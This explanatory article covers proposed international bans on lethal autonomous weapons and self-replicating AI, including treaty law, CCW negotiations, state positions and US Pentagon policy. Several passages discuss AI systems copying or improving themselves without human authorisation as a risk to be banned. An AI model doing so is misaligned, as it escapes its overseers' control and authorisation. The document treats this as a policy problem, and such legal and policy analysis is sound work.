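# Non-derogable international bans on lethal autonomous weapons and self-replicating AI

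## The two proposed bans and the law they would join

A lethal autonomous weapon system is a weapon that, once activated, can identify, select and engage targets without human intervention. Self-replicating AI is an AI system that makes a working copy of itself without human authorisation. Some scientists, campaigners and former statesmen want international law to forbid both, with no exceptions. Both appear in the Global Call for AI Red Lines, a public appeal that Nobel Peace Prize laureate Maria Ressa announced at a United Nations meeting on 22 September 2025.

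More than 200 people and 70 organisations had signed the call by launch day, including ten Nobel laureates and nine former heads of state or ministers, according to Global Call for AI Red Lines' *Former Heads of State, Nobel Laureates, and Thought Leaders Urge International Agreement* (2025). The organisers were two non-profits, the French Center for AI Safety and The Future Society, and a research centre at the University of California, Berkeley. The list has since passed 300 people and 90 organisations, though their signatures do not bind any government. Signatories include Mary Robinson, a former president of Ireland, the AI researchers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, and employees of companies that a ban would regulate, such as Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist.

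The Global Call for AI Red Lines urges governments to reach an international agreement on red lines for AI, with robust enforcement, by the end of 2026. Its organisers define a red line as a prohibition on something "too dangerous to permit under any circumstances". Their suggested timetable, however, only had treaty negotiations starting by that deadline. They hoped for either a UN General Assembly resolution inviting negotiations or a joint statement by willing ministers launching them. UN Secretary-General António Guterres set a later date on 23 November 2026, five weeks before the campaign's deadline, when he asked states to develop a framework for managing AI risks within a year, as Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026) reported.

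The organisers list autonomous weapons and self-replication as examples of possible red lines. The campaign endorses no particular red line and leaves the definitions to scientists and diplomats. The wording of the two examples is far from treaty text, and they prohibit different stages of activity. The weapons example would prohibit deploying and using systems that kill people without meaningful human control and clear human accountability. Meaningful human control requires that people have enough understanding of, and power over, a weapon's use of force to decide its effects and answer for them. An army could still develop and store such a weapon. The self-replication example would prohibit developing, as well as deploying, AI systems "capable of replicating or significantly improving themselves" without explicit human authorisation. It covers self-improvement as well as copying, though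 the two are different. Developing a system with either capability without authorisation would break the rule, even if the system never used it.

Diplomacy on autonomous weapons is far more advanced than diplomacy on self-replicating AI. Governments have discussed autonomous weapons for more than ten years and have had a dedicated group of experts on the subject since 2017. In October 2026, 163 states backed a resolution in a UN General Assembly committee calling for negotiations, according to Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026), but a treaty conference in Geneva the next month gave the experts two more years without deciding whether the result will be binding.

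A ban on self-replicating AI has been proposed, and some laboratory tests support it, but there is no draft text and there are no negotiating meetings. Its best-known support is a 2024 statement from scientists meeting in Beijing, which called for limits on AI systems that can replicate or evolve without human oversight. Governments have so far discussed AI in more general terms. The first UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance took place in Geneva in July 2026, and the second is due in New York in May 2027, according to dpa-AFX's *At UN Summit UN Chief Calls For Far-reaching, Worldwide Controls On AI*. In September 2026, 22 political leaders called for control of the most advanced AI models. Their statement was non-binding and left open which capabilities should trigger action, according to Hindustan Times' *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* (2026). The United States,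 China, Britain and France did not sign it.

### How international law comes to bind a state

States would have to create either ban themselves, because no world legislature exists to pass it. They make international law mostly by agreeing to treaties and by following practices that become customary law.

The United Nations' *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties* (1969) sets the rules for treaties. It defines a treaty as a written agreement between states that is governed by international law, whatever its title. A protocol is therefore a treaty too, usually one attached to an earlier treaty. Much of the Convention codified customs that states already followed, as LegaCarta's *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties* explains, so many of its rules bind even states that never joined it.

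A treaty binds a state only once the state agrees to be bound, even if its delegates helped draft the text and voted for it. States often give this consent by ratification, a formal act that follows signature. A state that has signed a treaty subject to ratification has a more limited duty in the meantime, which is not to defeat the treaty's object and purpose. Once the treaty is in force for it, the state must perform it in good faith and cannot use its own domestic law as an excuse for failing to do so. A state may also join with a reservation, a declaration that excludes or alters some of the treaty's terms for that state. The Vienna Convention permits reservations unless the treaty rules them out or the reservation is incompatible with the treaty's object and purpose.

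A treaty normally creates no obligations for a state that never joins, unless that state accepts them expressly and in writing. Staying out is therefore the simplest way around any weapons ban. If every country but five joined a ban on autonomous weapons, those five could go on building them, and the treaty would give no one legal grounds to complain.

Customary law can bind states that do not join a treaty. RULAC's *International humanitarian law*, part of an online guide to the law of armed conflict, describes custom as unwritten rules that come from a general practice accepted as law and bind all parties to a conflict, whatever treaties they have joined. A treaty rule can later become custom. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) teaches that custom can fill the gap when states decline to ratify a weapons convention. This is a difficult route for the weapons ban because custom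 grows out of what states do, and armed forces are putting more autonomy into their weapons. In a March 2026 paper, the ICRC (2026) warned that without clear limits, future practice could erode people's existing protections. The difficulty is more basic for self-replicating AI, since there is hardly any state practice from which a custom could grow.

Treaties also bind only states, which is a greater limit for the ban on self-replicating AI than for the ban on autonomous weapons. A government that joins a weapons ban can give orders to its own army, but most developers of advanced AI are private companies, which a treaty would reach through national law. The Red Lines organisers accept this and expect each government to license advanced systems, require safety audits and punish violations at home.

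### The law of war and the Martens clause

A ban on autonomous weapons would add to international humanitarian law, the law of armed conflict, which already applies to them. The ICRC describes this law as rules intended, for humanitarian reasons, to limit war's effects. The debate centers on three of its duties: parties to a conflict must distinguish civilians from fighters, avoid disproportionate harm to civilians, and take feasible precautions to protect them.

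The encyclopedia entry *Warfare* (2026) gives the example of a sentry gun that, once a commander switches it on, engages any moving object within a set area. Distinction requires the attacker to tell a soldier from a farmer, but this gun detects only movement. Proportionality forbids firing at an enemy soldier next to a crowded bus if the expected harm to the passengers would be excessive compared with the military gain, and the gun cannot weigh the two. Precautions require the commander to take "constant care" to spare civilians, in the wording of the British Red Cross's *International humanitarian law*. This could mean fencing the area, limiting the hours of operation or keeping someone at the switch.

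Better sensors would solve part of this problem, but they might not address the ICRC's greatest worry, that a person's status can change quickly before a strike. A soldier who drops his rifle and raises his hands is no longer a lawful target, though his uniform and heat signature are the same as they were ten seconds earlier. A target profile written in advance is poorly suited to such changes.

Opponents of a new treaty respond that the existing duties already forbid switching on the sentry gun in a market street, and may well allow it in an empty, fenced strip of border. They argue that the law is adequate and states need to apply it. *Warfare* also puts two defensive systems, the US Navy's Phalanx and Israel's Iron Dome, in the same class as the sentry gun, so a ban on every weapon that fits the definition would include equipment that its owners regard as life-saving. Supporters of a treaty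 reply that general duties leave each army to judge its own machines, case by case and usually in secret.

Some of those supporters think existing law already provides a basis for a ban. In 1899 a peace conference at The Hague produced rules for war on land. The delegates knew that the rules were incomplete, so they added a fallback to the preamble, based on a declaration by Professor von Martens. Under the original wording, reproduced in *The Martens Clause and the Laws of Armed Conflict* (Ticehurst, 2025), people in cases that the rules do not cover remain protected by principles that result from established usage, "the laws of humanity and the requirements of the public conscience". Article 1(2) of the 1977 Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions contains a modern version of this Martens clause, and Staiano notes that the International Court of Justice addressed the clause in its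 advisory opinion on nuclear weapons. Human Rights Watch, which campaigns for a ban, treats the clause as a baseline of protection where no specific treaty exists, and argues that governments should examine fully autonomous weapons under it.

An ICRC (2017) blog post sets out a narrow reading of the Martens Clause, on which it merely confirms that customary law still applies where treaties run out. On that reading, the clause adds nothing to the case against autonomous weapons that custom does not already supply. On the broad reading, which human rights organisations often prefer, humanity and public conscience are sources of law in their own right and can make a practice unlawful even though no treaty mentions it. Even if the broad reading prevails, the clause is a poor substitute for a treaty, though a good argument for writing one. Lawyers would still have to say which autonomous weapons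 offend the public conscience, including whether sentry guns or Iron Dome do, and the 1899 preamble that contains the clause does not provide for inspections.

Humanitarian law provides very little basis for the self-replication ban because it governs armed conflict, and an AI model that copies itself out of a company's data centre in peacetime falls outside it. Advocates of the ban can use the weapons treaties as templates, but they have no equivalent body of law to extend.

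### The convention where the weapons talks take place

A new weapons rule would fit most naturally in the 1980 Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), which states designed to be expanded. UNODA, the UN's disarmament office, describes it as a framework treaty with general provisions and attached protocols that contain the prohibitions and restrictions. The five existing protocols cover fragments that X-rays cannot detect, mines and booby traps, incendiary weapons, blinding lasers, and explosives left behind after a war. Any party may propose another protocol.

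Campaigners often cite the blinding-laser protocol, which prohibits the use and transfer of lasers designed to cause permanent blindness. States adopted it in 1995, before anyone had used such lasers in war, which shows that they can forbid a weapon in advance. But the protocol binds only the states that consent to it. In March 2025 the CCW had 128 parties, and only 111 of them had joined the laser protocol, according to UNODA's *High Contracting Parties and Signatories CCW*. A protocol on autonomous weapons would also start with no parties, and a state could attend every session of the talks and then decline to join.

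The parties to the CCW would first have to adopt a ban, and they decide by consensus, so individual countries can block a proposal that many others support, as Anews explains. Stop Killer Robots, a campaign coalition, counted more than 95 countries that spoke in favor of a treaty at the November 2026 conference. Major military powers, reportedly including the United States and Russia, opposed an immediate mandate to negotiate binding rules, and the conference did not produce one. Reaching Critical Will, a disarmament group, complains that heavily armed states have used consensus as a veto for years, and it wants the talks moved elsewhere.

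Under the Vienna Convention, an international conference adopts a treaty text by a two-thirds vote unless the same majority chooses another rule, so international law doesn't require consensus. The case for consensus is practical, because the main military powers might comply with a text they have accepted but are free to stay out of one adopted over their objections. However, consensus also lets those powers decide how strong the text can be.

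### Three meanings of "non-derogable"

Advocates of both bans want them to be "non-derogable", the legal term for rules that nobody may set aside. The term covers at least three separate demands.

One meaning of "non-derogable" is that the rule holds in emergencies. Some human rights treaties use the idea this way, letting a government suspend certain rights in a public emergency but never the prohibition of torture. This protection is almost essential for a weapons ban, which could otherwise lapse when fighting starts and the ban is most needed. Drafters cannot rely on general treaty law to provide it. The Vienna Convention allows states to suspend a treaty where its terms permit or all the parties agree, and it expressly leaves open how an outbreak of hostilities affects treaties between the states concerned.

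Another demand is that no state should be able to leave. Withdrawal is a state's lawful exit from a treaty, usually after a notice period. It differs from suspension, since a treaty can apply in full during a war and still allow any member to withdraw on a year's notice. Under the Vienna Convention, states may not withdraw from a treaty that has no exit clause unless the parties meant to allow it or the nature of the treaty implies a right to withdraw. A treaty that does not allow withdrawal still binds only the states that joined it.

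The most ambitious demand is for a peremptory norm (*jus cogens*), a rule that the international community of states as a whole accepts as allowing no derogation and that voids any conflicting treaty. Derogation here means contracting out, as when two governments agree between themselves that a rule will not apply to them, and has little to do with emergencies. A peremptory norm would bind even states that never signed a ban. Unlike the other items on this list, it cannot be created by drafting alone, because its status depends on that collective acceptance.

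Some senses of "non-derogable" are much harder to achieve than others. Writing "in all circumstances, including armed conflict" into a treaty is easy. Persuading a nuclear-armed government to give up its right to withdraw is much harder, and peremptory status might take decades or never come. The Red Lines organisers' phrase "under any circumstances" fits the emergency sense best and doesn't settle whether states could withdraw.

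States that want either ban would have to define what it forbids, adopt a text in some forum, rule out suspension, reservations and withdrawal, verify that other states comply, and enforce the ban when they don't. The weapons talks are somewhere between defining and adopting. Work on defining the self-replication ban has barely begun. The Global Call for AI Red Lines proposes that any future treaty include a clear list of prohibitions, auditable verification and an independent body to oversee both, but none of these would stop a government from withdrawing after giving notice.

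## Deciding which autonomous weapons to prohibit

Hardly anyone in this debate wants to prohibit every lethal autonomous weapon system, since a total ban would also remove missile defences such as Iron Dome. Drafters therefore have to decide which systems to prohibit, and the main proposals differ on this.

### Where each proposal draws the line

Human Rights Watch and Stop Killer Robots, the coalition it co-founded, want the broadest ban. *A Hazard to Human Rights* (Human Rights Watch, 2025) proposes a treaty forbidding the development, production and use of weapons that by their nature operate without meaningful human control, and of weapons that target people. Other autonomous weapons would stay legal under rules that keep people in control. For example, operators would have to understand how a system works and be able to intervene, and the treaty would limit where and how long it could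 run. A general duty to keep meaningful human control over the use of force would cover weapons nobody has thought of yet. The treaty would also apply to police forces, whereas the Geneva talks have concentrated on war.

The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) wants a two-tier approach that bans some autonomous weapons and restricts the use of the rest. The ICRC's *A Key Opportunity to Prevent the Development of Unacceptable Autonomous Weapons* (June 2026) proposes banning weapons that pose an unacceptable risk of violating humanitarian law, including unpredictable ones and those that target people directly. For the others, states would limit the types of target and the area, duration and scale of use.

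The campaigners' plan, like the Red Cross's, has two tiers, so the two are closer than the slogans suggest. Both would ban weapons that target people. The campaigners' other test is human control, while the Red Cross's is the risk of an unlawful result. An anti-ship weapon that behaves very predictably but can't be recalled after launch might pass the Red Cross's test and fail the campaigners'.

UN Secretary-General António Guterres takes the same position in stronger language. In 2019 he called machines that can take lives without human involvement "politically unacceptable, morally repugnant", as quoted in a guide from the World Federation of United Nations Associations, WFUNA (2023). He has since joined the ICRC's president in appealing for a treaty. Austria took up that appeal in September 2026 at a preparatory meeting for the Geneva conference. It called for a protocol that separates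 acceptable weapons from unacceptable ones, according to the automatic transcript in the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*.

Russia told the same meeting that it saw no convincing argument for any new restriction or prohibition. In its view, humanitarian law already applies in full, and each state should decide how to exercise human control. The United States held an only roughly similar position, though people often group it with Russia. Its delegate wanted more work on how existing rules apply and voluntary exchanges about national practice, but did not reject a binding text. Two months later, however, the United States was reportedly among the powers that opposed an immediate mandate to negotiate one.

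Positions differ on when to prohibit a sentry gun that fires at anything moving inside a set area. Campaigners and the Red Cross would ban it if its targets include people. Russia would judge its legality by where the commander switches it on. China's answer would depend largely on whether the gun can be switched off.

### China's "unacceptable" weapons

China has proposed a prohibition too, on a very small category. China's *Working paper on Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2022) divides these weapons into "unacceptable" and "acceptable" ones and lists five basic characteristics of the unacceptable kind:

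- It carries a lethal payload.
- No human intervenes or has control at any point in the task.
- Nobody can stop it once it has started.
- It kills and maims regardless of conditions, scenarios and targets.
- It learns from its surroundings and expands its own capabilities beyond what people expected.

The paper suggests that states could ban weapons with all five characteristics, using the blinding-laser protocol as a model. Acceptable weapons may be highly autonomous, as long as they comply with humanitarian law and people can suspend them at any time.

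The Chinese paper's ban loses most of its force because it covers only weapons that have all the listed characteristics. The Lieber Institute's *Human Oversight with Chinese Characteristics*, an analysis from the US military academy at West Point, reads the list this way and concludes that a weapon missing any one characteristic could still be lawful with "appropriate" human involvement. A drone swarm that nobody can recall, but that does not learn, would escape the prohibition. Strictly, the Chinese paper would not classify such a swarm as acceptable either, since an acceptable weapon must have a way to stop it.

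The fourth item, killing regardless of target, narrows the category further. Such killing already breaches the duty of distinction, so using a weapon with all five characteristics would be illegal today, and it is hard to think of an army that would want one. A ban could still stop states from developing such weapons, but when China first called for a ban, in April 2018, its delegation stressed that it meant a ban on use only. On the same day, the Chinese air force released details of a contest for fully autonomous drone swarms, according to CNAS's *China's Strategic Ambiguity and Shifting Approach to Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2018).

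It is a little unclear whether China still supports this category. China set out the criteria in a position paper in April 2018, which the American legal publication Lawfare summarised at the time, and repeated them in 2022. It neither restated nor withdrew them in its 2025 working paper or its brief statement of September 2026. They remain the most detailed account of what China would ban.

### The Red Cross's two prohibitions

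The ban on unpredictable weapons should be the easier of the two to defend. The ICRC objects that users of autonomous weapons will often not know who or what a weapon will strike, or when and where. It adds that non-deterministic AI, which can respond differently to the same input, makes this worse. A commander who cannot foresee an attack's effects cannot judge whether the attack is lawful. Armies have a selfish reason to support the ban, because an unpredictable weapon also endangers the side that fires it.

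Drafters would have to set a threshold for how much uncertainty is too much, which is difficult because artillery shells miss too. Even the general principle has met resistance in Geneva. Brazil complained in September 2026 that the experts' final text no longer referred to predictability and reliability.

The ban on targeting people looks harder to achieve than the ban on unpredictable weapons, probably because it would prohibit something the law now allows. The ban on unpredictable weapons largely spells out what humanitarian law already implies. But enemy soldiers are lawful targets unless they have surrendered or are out of action through wounds or sickness, and a ban on targeting people would forbid an autonomous weapon from attacking enemy infantry even if it worked perfectly. A government that sees no need for new law, as Russia does, would therefore give up more by accepting this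 ban. Supporters can count it as an advantage that better sensors would not make these attacks legal, since the rule would not go out of date as the technology improved.

The ICRC's proposed ban on targeting people covers only weapons that target them "directly", so a drone that hunts tanks seems to fall in the restricted tier, even though it kills the people inside. If the objection is that no algorithm should select a person for death, it applies to a tank crew as much as to a rifleman. The distinction makes more sense as a way to protect civilians, who are rarely in tanks but can be very hard to tell from infantry with a heat sensor. In its 2022 paper, China also asks states to distinguish anti-equipment weapons from anti-personnel ones, but it doesn't base a prohibition on the difference.

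### Dignity, blame and judgement

Campaigners' most basic objection to autonomous weapons is that they violate human dignity. Human Rights Watch argues that a machine cannot understand or respect the value of a human life, and that a weapon that selects people by weight, heat or sound reduces them to data points.

One objection is that an artillery shell understands nothing either. Supporters can answer that a person chose the shell's target. Autonomous weapons are more like anti-personnel landmines, which are set off by their victims and which many states have banned by treaty. A harder objection is that if autonomous weapons killed fewer civilians than soldiers do, a ban on dignity grounds would mean that some people die so that a human can make the decision. Human Rights Watch doubts that the machines would do better, but it also holds that the dignity problem would remain if they did.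 Better technology therefore would not resolve the dignity objection, but that objection is unlikely to persuade anyone who judges weapons by their results.

The accountability gap is a more practical worry, since it may be hard to hold anyone responsible if an autonomous drone kills a family. Human Rights Watch sees obstacles to convicting an operator for the unpredictable actions of a machine he could not understand, and legal difficulties in suing the programmers or the manufacturer. The usual reply is to hold the commander who launched the drone responsible. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026) describes draft legislation in which a US Senate committee took this approach in June 2026. The draft would require systems to leave commanders and operators with "ultimate human responsibility" and to keep records of their target data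 and logic.

Holding the commander responsible works well when the commander could have known what the weapon would do. Otherwise, either no one is held responsible or someone is punished for a malfunction. Banning unpredictable weapons would therefore close much of this accountability gap without the need to ban predictable ones.

Proportionality requires weighing expected civilian harm against military gain. Human Rights Watch says that autonomous weapons would lack the judgement to do this, and doubts that software could ever match people at such tasks. Given how fast AI has improved, it would be risky to rest a treaty on that doubt. Defenders of these weapons can also argue that the machine need not weigh anything, because the commander does so beforehand and then confines the weapon to a place and time where that assessment will hold. This is convincing for a warship that turns on its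 missile defences in open sea for ten minutes, but much less so for a drone that searches a town for six hours, because a school bus could arrive long after the commander's assessment. The two-tier approach addresses this problem by limiting the area and duration of an attack.

### Precision, speed and spread

Russia claims that autonomous weapons have large humanitarian advantages, and China said in a 2022 paper that military AI should help protect civilians and reduce casualties among combatants. Such benefits are plausible because machines do not panic or take revenge. The ICRC responds that promoters of new weapons often promise precision, but that today's most technologically sophisticated wars have brought widespread and indiscriminate devastation.

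Neither claim settles the matter, because Russia gave the September meeting no figures and the ICRC's observation is about whole wars. Commanders in a war also decide how many strikes to order, so civilian deaths could rise even if a weapon is more accurate. A comparison of the harm from autonomous and human-aimed strikes in similar conditions would be useful evidence.

The argument that autonomous weapons are needed for their speed is very strong for missile defence, where a crew may have only seconds to react. But it is a weak objection to the proposed bans, because both the campaigners and the Red Cross would allow interceptors that work within limits. It matters more for offensive weapons. According to *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, a June 2026 Bloomberg report carried by NDTV, new US targeting doctrine holds that the pace of war and rivals' progress in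 AI "may require" completely autonomous systems. By this reasoning, each side's autonomous weapons justify the other's. A ban would remove that justification if both sides joined, but would leave a side that joined alone exposed. In September, Singapore similarly doubted that a binding treaty would be effective without the states that have significant capabilities.

KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026) also recounts long-standing warnings from AI researchers and international organisations that such weapons could quickly escalate wars. Two opposing systems might trade fire before a commander on either side learned that the first shot was a mistake. China's test of whether people can stop a weapon is only limited reassurance, because an off switch helps only if someone has time to use it.

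The ICRC also expects autonomous weapons to spread to armed groups and criminal organisations. A ban on production would reduce the supply to armed groups, which get some of their weapons from state arsenals and arms manufacturers. This partly answers an objection opponents could raise, that such groups would ignore a ban and only law-abiding states would be left without the weapons. A ban would do less about improvised weapons, because the underlying technologies have civilian as well as military uses, as China noted in a 2022 paper, and no treaty is likely to take cheap drones and image-recognition software off the market.

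### What armies already use

The ICRC correctly calls autonomous weapons "already a reality", but the best-established examples are not the ones that worry people most. Human Rights Watch notes that systems such as Iron Dome and Phalanx, which have been in service for years, have operated against limited types of target, in limited places and for limited periods.

Loitering munitions, drones that stay in the air searching for a target before attacking, are harder to classify. The term refers to how the weapon flies, not whether a person approved the strike, so a report that an army used one does not show that the weapon selected its target without human approval.

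The same caution applies to Israel's wars in Gaza and Lebanon. AP's *Trump calls for military to accelerate use of AI while protecting Americans* (2026) reports that American technology companies helped Israel track targets, and that soaring civilian deaths raised fears that these tools had contributed to the toll. This is evidence about AI that helps people find targets, and it does not establish that a machine selected and struck anyone without human intervention. It therefore cannot count as a documented use of a lethal autonomous weapon.

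Some analysts think the distinction is getting harder to maintain. *Defining Autonomy*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, argues for treating the "kill chain", the sequence from finding a target to striking it, as a weapon system in its own right. Such a definition could cover software that picks targets for a hundred missiles, none of which is autonomous by itself.

### American policy on human judgement

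The United States regulates these weapons through an internal Pentagon policy, Directive 3000.09. Ashton Carter, then deputy secretary of defense, issued it in November 2012 (Congressional Research Service, 2026), and the Pentagon revised it in January 2023. Its central clause requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force" (Department of Defense, *DoDD 3000.09*, 2023). The directive also requires rigorous testing of hardware and software. It is not a ban, and a Pentagon official told Breaking Defense (2023) that it does not prohibit the development of any particular weapon system.

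The directive relies on the word "appropriate", which it has never clearly defined. Human Rights Watch (2023) called the revision a missed opportunity to resolve the ambiguity. Flexibility is useful because an interceptor and a drone over a city need different supervision, but it also lets the Pentagon judge its own weapons against a standard it can interpret as loosely as it likes.

President Trump ordered another revision of the directive on 5 June 2026. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) gave the Pentagon 90 days, until early September, to update it and required a review every year after that. The update was meant to keep pace with AI and ensure that AI systems operate within the chain of command.

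Other Pentagon documents and decisions from 2026 point towards more autonomy. The targeting doctrine that the Pentagon approved in April, which Bloomberg reviewed, describes a future shift from humans initiating actions to AI initiating them while humans monitor. The Pentagon responded that a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions and that its AI does not select or strike targets autonomously. This response is consistent with the doctrine, which describes a possible future rather than current practice. The Pentagon has also resisted outside limits. When the AI company Anthropic asked for a contractual assurance that the military would not use its technology in fully autonomous weapons, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth insisted that the military be free to use it for any purpose the Pentagon deemed lawful, and the dispute went to court.

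In September Hegseth announced an Autonomous Warfare Command, which should begin operating by October 2027 (Vincent, 2026, *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*). Its mission is to build and sustain cheap unmanned systems in large numbers. Unmanned systems need not be autonomous, since a soldier can fly a drone by remote control, but a force with far more drones than pilots will have a strong reason to automate them.

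The Pentagon's oversight of AI is weaker than its official language suggests. In October the Government Accountability Office, which audits the executive branch for Congress, published a survey of officials on ten Pentagon AI projects, some of which identify targets automatically. KJZZ reports that four of the ten officials said their project's requirements did not align with the Pentagon's "responsible AI" tenets, and three did not know whether anyone would monitor the system after deployment. The tenets come from a 2021 memo that is separate from Directive 3000.09 and is nonbinding guidance. The office that teaches them had filled three of its ten posts by February.

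The Senate committee's draft would put the directive's standard into law and make it more specific. Human operators would have to be able to supervise a system and intervene or shut it down, and the system would need fail-safes for manual control. The draft still urges the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of these technologies, and its categorical prohibition covers only the decision to launch or detonate a nuclear weapon.

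## Writing human control into a weapons ban

All the governments in the Geneva talks accept that people should keep some control over autonomous weapons, even Russia, which wants each state to decide how. It is much harder to write a rule specific enough for a commander to break. The experts spent 30 days of formal meetings between 2024 and 2026 working on an agreed text, and on 4 September 2026 they adopted a set of "elements" for a possible future instrument. The elements are not binding, but the experts will probably start from them in their two further years of work.

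### From "meaningful" to "context-appropriate"

In 2013 the campaign group Article 36 began calling for "meaningful human control", which became the best-known phrase in the debate. The word "meaningful" excludes control that is only formal. Suppose an officer has four seconds to approve each target that a computer proposes, and sees only a coloured box on a map. Nothing fires without her approval, but few people would call her control meaningful, because she has no way of knowing what she is approving.

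Nobody specified how many seconds or how much information the phrase required. Its vagueness helped it spread, since governments with very different weapons could endorse it, but a court would have found it hard to apply.

The parties to the CCW held expert meetings on the subject in 2014, 2015 and 2016 and then created the Group of Governmental Experts, as Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems* recounts. In 2019 the group agreed on eleven guiding principles, which do not mention meaningful human control. Under the principles, people remain responsible for decisions to use a weapon, because accountability cannot pass to a machine, and armed forces operate weapons within a responsible chain of human command and control. This is a weaker requirement than meaningful human control, because an army could arguably meet it by naming a colonel who answers for whatever a drone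 does, even if the colonel cannot stop the drone.

In return, campaigners got principles that the United States and Russia also accepted. But at the CCW's 2021 review conference, states managed only to recognise the 2019 principles again, according to Stern's German news report *Internationale Gemeinschaft scheitert mit Ächtung sogenannter Killer-Roboter*. The American delegation preferred a non-binding text, and Russia did not want to commit itself in advance.

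In 2023 the parties asked the experts for elements of an instrument "without prejudging its nature", so no party had to agree in advance that it would be a treaty. The group's chair, Ambassador Robert in den Bosch of the Netherlands, revised a "rolling text" as the talks went on. His drafts used the phrase "context-appropriate human judgement and control". In 2025 he submitted a background paper on it, which appears in Reaching Critical Will's *Documents from the 2025 CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2025).

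"Meaningful" sets a minimum that applies everywhere, at least in principle, while "context-appropriate" lets the minimum vary with the situation, so it is as loose as "appropriate" in the Pentagon's directive. "Judgement" also comes from the directive. A commander can exercise judgement before a launch and then do nothing more, whereas "control" suggests that someone can still intervene. The chair used both "judgement" and "control", which kept the campaigners and the Americans working from the same text, though they probably read it differently.

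The chair's drafts also make a less visible change to the purpose of control. Campaigners want human control partly because they believe a person should make the decision to kill, whatever the results. The drafts require human judgement and control to ensure that a weapon's use and effects comply with international law. If a machine ever complied better without supervision, its owner would have little reason under this wording to keep a person involved.

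Critics noticed the shift, and UNODA (2026) lists a side event at the experts' last session with the words "the Retreat from 'Meaningful'" in its title. In March 2026, the campaign coalition Stop Killer Robots still insisted that accountability is only possible with meaningful human control (*Statement on Box V*, 2026). Defenders of the longer phrase can point to one real gain: the chair attached a list of concrete measures to it, while "meaningful human control" never had an agreed list.

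### The December 2025 draft

The GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text*, a draft dated 18 December 2025, has five parts. The experts had reached provisional consensus on the wording, on the understanding that no part was final until the whole text was.

The draft opens with a "characterization", a word that commits states to less than "definition" would. It applies the familiar test that a system must be able to identify, select and engage a target, all without human intervention. A weapon still qualifies if an operator sets the parameters of the target, for instance by telling a drone to look for tanks. Delegates were slow to agree on even this much. Varella (2025), in *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 4*, describes a week in September 2025 when they debated a revised version from the chair on Thursday and new wording from the Red Cross on Friday.

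Countries also disagreed about the word "lethal." The draft covers a weapon even if it can be used without killing anyone, for example to destroy an empty truck. Human Rights Watch's *Statement to CCW GGE Consultation on Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2026) recommended deleting the word. South Korea later wanted to add a reference to lethal force or causing death. Panama objected that lethality has no basis in humanitarian law, which protects civilians from injury as well as death.

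The second part of the draft affirms that humanitarian law applies to these weapons and places its obligations on people and states, "not on machines". It also contains a version of the Martens clause.

The third part of the draft prohibits states from using an autonomous weapon that by nature causes unnecessary suffering, is inherently indiscriminate or cannot otherwise comply with humanitarian law. This rule applies "in all circumstances", so it is non-derogable in the sense that states cannot suspend it in an emergency. Another rule forbids using a weapon when its users cannot anticipate and limit its effects as the law requires, so the same munition could be legal over a desert radar site and illegal over a town. The draft also forbids attacks on civilians and civilian objects.

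Under a further paragraph, states "shall refrain" from manufacturing, acquiring, stockpiling or transferring autonomous weapons that they cannot use lawfully. They could keep a minimum number for training and for developing countermeasures, but would have to destroy them once they were no longer needed.

For weapons that remain legal, states "should" ensure human judgement and control through measures that include these:

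- People operate the weapon within a responsible chain of command, and a human assesses the legal obligations, with due regard for ethics.
- Users limit the types of target, the duration, the area and the number of engagements, so that they can anticipate and control the effects.
- The system cannot significantly change its mission parameters without human intervention, including by learning during the mission.
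- Someone can deactivate the weapon in good time, or it can destroy, deactivate or neutralise itself.
- The weapon operates inside a defined perimeter and only against military objects.

These measures are far more useful to a commander than an adjective. For example, an order could send a drone over four square kilometres for 40 minutes and allow it two strikes on artillery pieces before a person has to approve more. Someone could later check whether the crew had followed that order. But the wording has gaps. It attaches an "and/or" to deactivation, so a drone that destroys itself after 40 minutes would seem to pass even if nobody could recall it when a family walked into the area in the fifth minute.

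The fourth part mainly covers legal review. Article 36 of Additional Protocol I, from which the campaign group takes its name, already requires parties to examine whether a new weapon would be illegal. The draft only recommends reviews, as something states should do "in addition to their legal obligations". In *Box IV* (2026), Stop Killer Robots proposed deleting those words because it wanted the recommendations to become duties. The draft's more original recommendation is that states review a weapon again after any modification that significantly affects how it finds and attacks targets. Unlike an artillery shell, a drone can behave differently after it passes review, because engineers can update its software.

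States should also test weapons in realistic simulations, train operators, reduce bias in the data and guard against automation bias, people's tendency to trust a machine's output too readily. When the experts returned to the subject in September, Mexico defended realistic testing, arguing that tests should reflect the unpredictability of real combat (transcript of the United Nations' *6th Meeting*, 2026).

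The accountability provisions in the fifth part repeat the 2019 principle that responsibility cannot pass to machines. They also require individual accountability and internal procedures for investigating possible violations. States should also give crews understandable interfaces and clear instructions. This helps prosecutors, because an officer who had a readable screen and proper training can't easily plead ignorance.

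### What states adopted in September 2026

The experts adopted their final report, document CCW/GGE.1/2026/3, at a meeting that ran into the early hours of 5 September. The Dutch foreign minister announced a consensus of 128 states, according to The Express Tribune's *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026). A United Nations transcript includes the chair's summary for the preparatory meeting that followed, which lists much the same components as the December draft: a characterisation, prohibitions and regulations, a requirement of human judgement and control, measures to reduce risk, and accountability. But the wording changed a good deal, and most of the changes weakened it.

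The characterisation in the December draft covered systems that "can" identify, select and engage a target, and the adopted version covers any system that "is capable of" doing so. Some delegations had wanted it to depend on what a weapon was designed for or on its primary function. Before the adoption, the chair read an understanding into the record, which is available in an automatic United Nations transcript. He said that the words "is capable of" govern the whole characterisation, and that a system's purpose and primary function are irrelevant to it. He added that the group had considered proposals based on purpose and primary function but had not adopted them.

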